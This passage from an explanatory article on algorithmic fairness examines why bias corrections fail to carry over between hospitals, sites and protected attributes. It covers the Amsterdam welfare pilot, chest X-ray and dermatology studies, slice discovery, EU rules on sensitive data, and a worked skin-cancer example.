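The gap could also be due to chance, and neither account of the pilot gives margins of error. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be 18.3%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, chance would be much less likely to produce the same relative difference.

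The city ran the journalists' tests itself, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual cases, and it could not fully reproduce its earlier results. The two accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers, so nobody could compare its errors with theirs.

In this case, a correction that worked on one set of applications did not produce equal error rates on a later set. This doesn't show that the correction caused the reversal, or that caseworkers are fairer. When the city ended the project, it returned to a process that it had analyzed and found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

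Few other public systems allow even this much scrutiny. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is little evidence on how systems behave in actual use. The Dutch standards body NEN has since published a guideline to help public bodies judge whether their profiling algorithms are fair, according to *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) by TNO, a research organisation that helped with the work.

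### From one hospital to another

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, used far more data to test whether fairness carries over. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The models covered four tasks (detecting one of three conditions, or recognising an X-ray with no abnormal finding) and four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex combined with race). For each combination of task and attribute, the researchers used six training methods (including ordinary training, resampling, group DRO and adversarial penalties), with 12 settings per method and three runs per setting.

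The fairness gap here is the difference between two groups in how often the model missed disease. In Boston, ordinary training left a gap of about 20 percentage points in detecting an enlarged heart between patients aged 80 to 100 and those aged 18 to 40. Group DRO and an adversarial penalty could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC.

The researchers then tested the models on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but models that were fairer in Boston were not consistently fairer elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five showed a negative correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere, and three more showed only a weak positive one. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98, so choosing the fairest Boston model would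 have worked well. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

In one example, a model trained in California wrongly labeled sick men and sick women as healthy at nearly the same rate, with a difference of 0.1 points. On the Boston images, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men, so the new gap was 0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.2 points. Removing the original gap would have made almost no difference, because nearly all of the new gap came from the larger rise for women after the move.

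Yang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose a model when only Boston data are available. Across 42 combinations of collection, task and attribute, the models whose internal representations contained the least information about the attribute had smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than the models with the smallest gaps in Boston. Jones and colleagues proved that hiding an attribute cannot improve predictions on familiar data. The two results are compatible because the link between attribute and disease can change at a new hospital.

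The evidence for this rule is weaker than it looks. The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for one comparison, but no rank test on two sets of 42 results can produce a value that small. The researchers probably counted 1,000 random resamples of the results as new data. The evidence on race is even weaker because only one of the five outside collections recorded it. A smaller gap also doesn't guarantee better care. In Boston, models with smaller gaps on the "no finding" task tended to have larger differences between groups in how well their scores matched the true risk.

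### People whom the fix leaves out

*Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) examined how often correcting for one attribute harms people defined by another, as with the widening gap for parents in Amsterdam. It tested 11 fairness methods on five datasets about income, reoffending, credit and healthcare, each with two protected attributes, such as sex and race. The researchers corrected for one attribute and measured fairness on the other, using four types of model and three fairness measures.

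Fairness on the attribute left out of the correction got worse in 57.5% of cases on average. That figure alone is weak evidence of harm, because a method with no real effect would make fairness slightly worse by chance in about half of cases. The 29.1% of cases where the change was both statistically significant and large are more informative. Results varied widely between methods.

| Method | Fairness on the other attribute got worse | Large, significant decline |
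|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| Adjusting predictions towards equalized odds | 22.5% | 3.3% |
| Changing uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Adding synthetic examples to balance the groups | 88.3% | 63.3% |

Reweighting, the method Amsterdam used, rarely caused a large decline in these tests. The third method in the table shows how harm can arise. When it corrects for sex, it changes uncertain decisions in favour of women and against men. If the original model favours men and White people, its uncertain cases often include White women and non-White men, because each group has one advantage and one disadvantage. Favouring these White women over these non-White men narrows the gap between the sexes but widens the gap between races.

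Correcting for both attributes together often avoids this. When Chen and colleagues did so with reweighting, the largest gap between any two combinations of the attributes shrank in 90% of cases, with almost no loss of accuracy. They had to balance the combinations, because setting a separate target for each attribute is not enough, as a hypothetical example with 100 applicants for 20 jobs shows.

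| Group | Applicants | Hired, no quota | Hired, sex quota | Hired, sex and race quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 35 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| White women | 45 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Non-White men | 15 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Non-White women | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without a quota, the employer hires 13 men and 7 women, although half of the applicants are women. It hires White and non-White applicants at the same rate, 20%. A quota of ten jobs for women closes the gap between the sexes, but the employer then hires 22.5% of White applicants and only 10% of non-White ones.

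The employer then adds a second quota that reserves four jobs for non-White applicants. The hires in the last column meet both quotas, with women getting half of the jobs and White and non-White applicants both hired at a rate of 20%. But all four reserved jobs go to men, and the employer hires none of the five non-White women. The employer could also meet both quotas by hiring seven White men, nine White women, three non-White men and one non-White woman, which is 20% of each group. An audit that compares only men with women and White with non-White applicants would produce the same results for both outcomes.

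Indian reservation rules can address this problem by reserving a share of places for women within each caste category. This works less well for very small groups. In a group of five applicants, one hire more or fewer changes the hiring rate by 20 percentage points, so a strict target for every combination would leave the employer little choice about whom to hire.

### The case for fixed legal categories

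The main argument for a fixed list of protected categories, even one that omits some people and hides differences among others, is that it makes the duty enforceable. An employer knows in advance which comparisons a court may make, and a regulator can compare the same groups across companies and over time. If each developer defined the groups for each system instead, it could choose ones for which the results look good. Amsterdam, for example, did not check its model for bias against parents, but a rule that listed parenthood would have required it to.

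A fixed list also limits false alarms. If an auditor tests 26 groups separately at a 5% significance level, they should expect about one false alarm even if the model treats every group equally (26 × 0.05 = 1.3). Movva and colleagues used a stricter threshold for this reason, but this also makes it easier to miss a real gap in a small group.

Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights names specific protected grounds, including language, property and birth, but introduces them with "such as", so a court can recognise a ground that the drafters did not name. This leaves employers less certain about what they have to check. Naming a ground is also not enough if nobody records it. Several people interviewed by Sambasivan and colleagues said that Indian data on employment or education by social group were often unavailable to the public, which makes caste discrimination hard to measure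 even though the Constitution forbids it.

Legal categories can serve as a minimum for reporting. A hospital could report results for the broad groups that its regulator requires and use narrower, locally chosen groups to search for problems. If it found that a model missed disease more often in Brazilian patients, it could check the result on the following year's patients before changing the model.

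## How can the attribute be checked before a method is applied?

A hospital that discovers its model misses more disease in one group still doesn't know which attribute to give a fairness method. Several checks can help it find out, but each needs some labelled data and can miss the real cause.

| Check | What it can detect | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Matched examples, such as generated faces that differ only in skin colour | Whether that attribute changes the model's output | Editing one attribute may alter another |
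| Limits on a gap measured with guessed race | Whether the data settle which group does worse | The limits may be too wide to be useful |
| Retraining with different penalties, as in the CelebA diagnosis | Whether a second cue is likely | Different causes can produce the same response |
| Independence tests between two sites | Which parts of the data changed | Small samples, unrecorded causes, a wrong causal graph |
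| Slice discovery | Possible causes that nobody had recorded | Chance patterns, and cues that people can't see |
| Test data balanced on the suspected cause | How much of a gap that cause explains | Somebody must label the cause first |

None of these checks can settle whether a difference between groups is legitimate.

### Testing what changed between two sites

A model that performs equally well for all groups at one hospital may not do so at the next, and the right response depends on what changed. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) test each part of the data separately for changes. One of their two applications was a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs and the patient's age and sex, choosing among 26 common conditions and a category for everything else. They trained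 it on 12,024 cases from a teledermatology service in two US states, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The table shows how often the model's top three answers included the correct condition.

| Age | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% |

The largest gap between age groups grew from about one point to almost 13. A developer might respond by applying a fairness method to age, but age could be one of several things that differ between the two places.

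The test starts from a causal graph. In this one, age and sex affect which condition a patient has, and all three affect the photographs. Another variable, S, records the site. For each variable U, the researchers ask whether the site affects U directly or only through U's causes in the graph, written pa(U). If it has no direct effect, then

P(U | pa(U), S = United States) = P(U | pa(U), S = Colombia).

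They checked this for each part of the data in turn.

1. Age and sex have no causes in the graph, so the researchers compared them directly. The median age was 40 in the US data and 44 in the Colombian data. The shares of men and women were similar.
2. For the skin conditions, they weighted the cases so that age and sex had the same distribution at both sites. Three of the 27 categories still differed significantly in frequency.
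3. For the photographs, they matched the sites on age, sex and condition. An image has too many pixels to compare one by one, so they compared the outputs of a classifier trained on the US images. These also differed significantly.

The weighting separates a direct effect of the site from an effect of its patients' ages. Suppose that at both sites, 20% of younger patients and 10% of older ones have eczema, but 30% of US patients and 50% of Colombian patients are older. Eczema then makes up 17% of US cases and 15% of Colombian ones. If each age group gets half of the total weight at each site, both figures become 15%.

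To check the test for false alarms, the researchers compared random samples of the US data with each other. The test gave a false alarm in 2% to 8.5% of comparisons, close to the intended 5%. The researchers also removed some of the younger acne patients to create a known change. The test detected the changes in age and in how common acne was, and correctly found no change in the photographs.

A significant result still doesn't show that the change caused the gap, and a non-significant one may only mean the sample was too small. The image test also misses any difference that the classifier's outputs don't reflect. No test can cover a variable that one site didn't record. For example, the US data included symptoms and medical history, but the Colombian data didn't.

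Adding more data doesn't necessarily make the sites more alike. Schrouff and colleagues added cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, which roughly doubled the training set. The combined data still differed from the Colombian data in all three respects, and now also in how common some cancer-related conditions were.

### Why fixes for simple changes fail

If only one thing changes, theory can sometimes predict which fairness guarantees will survive. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies the case where a disease becomes more or less common within each group but looks the same as before. It proves that a model that satisfied equalized odds will still satisfy it, whereas demographic parity generally fails.

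Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups are ill, and in both groups a model flags 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people. If illness then rises to 40% in one group, the error rates stay the same, but the model flags 38% of that group and 24% of the other.

The guarantee for equalized odds would not apply to the skin model, because the photographs had changed even among patients with the same age, sex and condition. Schrouff and colleagues call a change in several parts of the data at once a compound shift, and their second application shows how such a shift can affect a fairness method. They used data from general units at a Boston hospital to train a model to predict which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. The new data came from the same hospital's heart units.

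Accuracy differed by up to about seven points between age groups in both kinds of unit. The researchers adjusted the model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds by age in the general units. The accuracy gap fell to 0.8 points there but grew to 11.4 points in the heart units, where the equalized odds gap also grew, from 0.05 to 0.16.

The tests showed that the heart patients were older and more often male (65%, compared with 50%). Even after adjustment, they differed in five previous illnesses and in the treatments they received. The reason for admission probably caused all of these differences, but the model's data did not include it. An adjustment fitted to age in one kind of unit was therefore unlikely to work in the other.

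Other methods keep only the inputs whose relationship to the prediction task should hold at both sites. In the intensive-care example, no inputs would remain, so the model would have to make the same prediction for everyone. Schrouff and colleagues suggest that developers collect a small amount of data early from the places where they expect to use a model, so that the tests can guide the choice of method.

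### Looking for a cause that nobody recorded

Independence tests need a list of variables. Slice discovery is used to look for causes missing from that list, by finding sets of similar examples, called slices, on which the model does unusually badly. Olesen and colleagues used it in the work that linked chest drains to the gap between men and women.

1. Represent each X-ray by the numbers that the classifier computes just before its prediction, compressed to 128 values.
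2. Group X-rays with similar values into clusters, with sick and healthy patients kept apart so that each cluster contains only one type of error.
3. Score each cluster by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label. For a sick patient, a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total and a prediction of 0.2 adds 0.64.
4. Look at the best and worst clusters and name what distinguishes them. When the researchers suspected heart-monitor wires, they labelled 100 images from each cluster they were comparing, which was much cheaper than labelling the whole collection.
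5. Test the suspected cause on balanced data, as the researchers did with drains.

Step 5 is necessary because a search through many clusters will often find one with a high error rate by chance. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of images of every kind, and a developer sorts 2,000 images at random into 50 clusters of 40. There is about a 62% chance that at least one cluster will have an error rate of 35% or more. If the developer looks for a common feature in that cluster, they may well find one. They should therefore test the feature on images that were not used in the search.

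People can also misread a real slice. *Where Does My Model Underperform* (2023), an evaluation of these tools with human users, found that different people drew different conclusions from the same slice, and that a description could fit most images in a slice even though the model did not do badly on such images in general. If a bad slice is mostly X-rays with wires, the model may still do well on other X-rays with wires. A developer can check a description by gathering more images that fit it and measuring the model's error rate on them.

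It is hard to know which slice discovery tool to trust. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to evaluate them, partly because people define the attributes of the same images differently. Researchers often test the tools on data where they already know the bad slices. *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes one score for such tests. For each known slice, it takes the ten most typical examples from every slice the tool found, counts how many belong to the known slice, and keeps only the highest count. Because the score doesn't account for false discoveries, a tool that reports three real slices and 100 meaningless ones can get the same score as a tool that reports only the three real ones.

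### Can a method find the groups by itself?

Some training methods work without group labels, which might avoid the problem. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a second model with extra copies of the examples a first model got wrong. If the first model relies on a shortcut, its mistakes will mostly be examples where the shortcut is misleading. On Waterbirds, the mistakes included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the rarest group.

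The developer still has to choose how long to train the first model and how many copies to make. The table shows worst-group accuracy when Liu and colleagues chose these settings in two ways.

| Method | Settings chosen by | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Just Train Twice | Average accuracy | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Worst-group accuracy | 86.7% | 81.1% |
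| Group DRO | Worst-group accuracy | 91.4% | 88.9% |

Just Train Twice did worse than well-tuned ordinary training when it had no labelled groups to guide its settings, but it did not need many labels. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation images gave 86.9%, about the same as the full set, although half that number gave only 76.0%. Most developers could realistically label a hundred or so examples, but they would still have to know which attribute to label. Liu and colleagues leave open whether such methods can work when the groups are wrong.

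The method also cannot distinguish a misleading shortcut from a labelling mistake. If a radiologist has marked a healthy patient as sick, a good first model will predict "healthy", contradicting the label, and the second model will train on many copies of the mislabelled case.

*AIA²* (Rao, Han and Huang, 2026) uses no group labels, even when choosing settings. It clusters texts that have similar meanings and get similar predictions, then compares the mix of labels in each cluster with the mix in the whole dataset. A language model writes new examples of whichever labels are scarce, based on the hardest examples for the classifier. The classifier is then retrained, and the process repeats over eight rounds. On five datasets, including hate speech and disaster tweets, the method's worst-group score was 0.3 to 1.5 points higher than the best competitor's.

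Those scores come from groups that people had labelled, for example by the disaster a tweet was about. Without such labels, Rao and colleagues could not have known that the worst group had improved. The clusters only partly matched these groups, with agreement ranging from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means identical. When they replaced the clusters with random ones, worst-group accuracy on the three classification datasets fell by only 0.9 to 2.5 points, so finding the right groups may explain only part of the method's success.

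Treating an unusual mix of labels as a defect builds an assumption about what is fair or relevant into the method. Suppose it groups doctors' notes into clusters, and 40% of the notes in a cluster of older patients record dementia, compared with 20% overall. The method could generate more notes about healthy older people, which would weaken a real link between age and dementia. It could therefore remove information about age that the model needs, even though nobody specified age as an attribute.

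### May a developer collect the attribute?

A developer who needs group labels may not be allowed to record them. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) explains that Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and take steps to correct it. The article's fifth paragraph originally let providers use special categories of data for this purpose, under strict conditions.

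The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, deleted that paragraph and moved the permission to a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may still use such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The new article extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, but does not require these additional organisations to look for bias.

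Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet the same conditions. They may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the task. The organisation must protect the sensitive data, limit who can see them and keep them from other parties. It must record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

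Two of these conditions could make checking harder. An outside auditor may be unable to see the data. An organisation that deletes the group labels after a correction may also have to collect new ones to check whether the correction still works a year later. The applicants or patients may have changed by then, as they may have in Amsterdam.

The permission already applies, but the duty to examine data for bias starts on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices.

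US car lenders generally may not ask customers about race or ethnicity, so a lender that suspects its model treats Black borrowers worse usually has to guess each borrower's race. It also has less legal reason to check now that the federal credit regulation no longer covers disparate impact.

### A worked case: missed skin cancers

Suppose a group of clinics uses a model to flag photographs of skin growths that may be cancer. Of 400 confirmed cancers, half of them in women, the model flagged 84% of the men's and 68% of the women's. The 16-point gap has a margin of error of about eight points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

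1. **Name the suspected cause.** Dermatologists look through the missed cancers and notice that few of the photographs show ink. Surgeons often draw around a growth before they remove it. Three quarters of the men's cancers have ink marks, but only a quarter of the women's do, because more of the men came through the surgical clinic. The model may be treating ink as a sign of cancer.

2. **Test it.** The clinics take 400 new cancers with the same proportions and compare men and women whose photographs are alike in this respect. The model finds 92% of marked cancers and 60% of unmarked ones in both sexes. That accounts for the whole gap, since 0.75 × 92 + 0.25 × 60 = 84 and 0.25 × 92 + 0.75 × 60 = 68. But the comparison between the sexes has a margin of error of about nine points for marked cancers and 16 for unmarked ones, so a second cause could still be present. The clinics therefore also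 photograph 100 growths before and after a surgeon marks them. The model's scores rise after marking, although the growths are the same.

3. **Choose the method.** Ink reflects a surgeon's decision and isn't part of the disease, so a good model doesn't need it. The clinics balance the training data by ink and diagnosis. For comparison, they also train a version balanced by sex and diagnosis, the remedy they would have chosen without the test.

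4. **Measure on legally relevant groups.** The clinics report results by sex, age and ethnic group, even though they changed the model using ink. Only 24 of the cancers are in Black patients. If the number found in this group fell from 18 to 15, the detection rate would drop by 12.5 points because of three people. The clinics need more cases before they can say whether the new version is worse for Black patients.

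5. **Compare with ordinary training.** Before seeing any results, the clinics decide to adopt a new version only if it finds at least five points more of the women's cancers, loses no more than three points for men, and adds no more than three points of false alarms for either sex. They then test all three versions on the same new photographs.

| Training | Cancers found, men | Cancers found, women | False alarms, men | False alarms, women |
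|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84% | 68% | 10% | 10% |
| Balanced by sex and diagnosis | 83% | 68% | 10% | 11% |
| Balanced by ink and diagnosis | 82% | 79% | 11% | 12% |

6. **Withhold what doesn't help.** The version balanced by sex fails the test, so the clinics discard it. The version balanced by ink passes, and they can adopt it once they have enough cases to check the smaller groups. Before another hospital uses it, they should repeat the measurements there.

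Patients can come to harm while these checks are under way. If the clinics see 100 women with skin cancer each month, the current model misses 32 of them and the version balanced by ink would miss 21, so each month of delay leads to 11 more missed cancers if nobody else reviews the photographs. The clinics should protect patients before they have a full explanation. A dermatologist could review every photograph that the model clears, which would help whatever the cause, though it would take up staff time that the model was meant to save. If the clinics can't spare the staff, they could stop using the model until they have a better one.

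The clinics should also set a deadline for testing, because an organisation that doesn't want to change its model can always ask for one more test. But even if the clinics had introduced the version balanced by sex in the first month, it would have missed the same 32 women, because sex was the wrong attribute.
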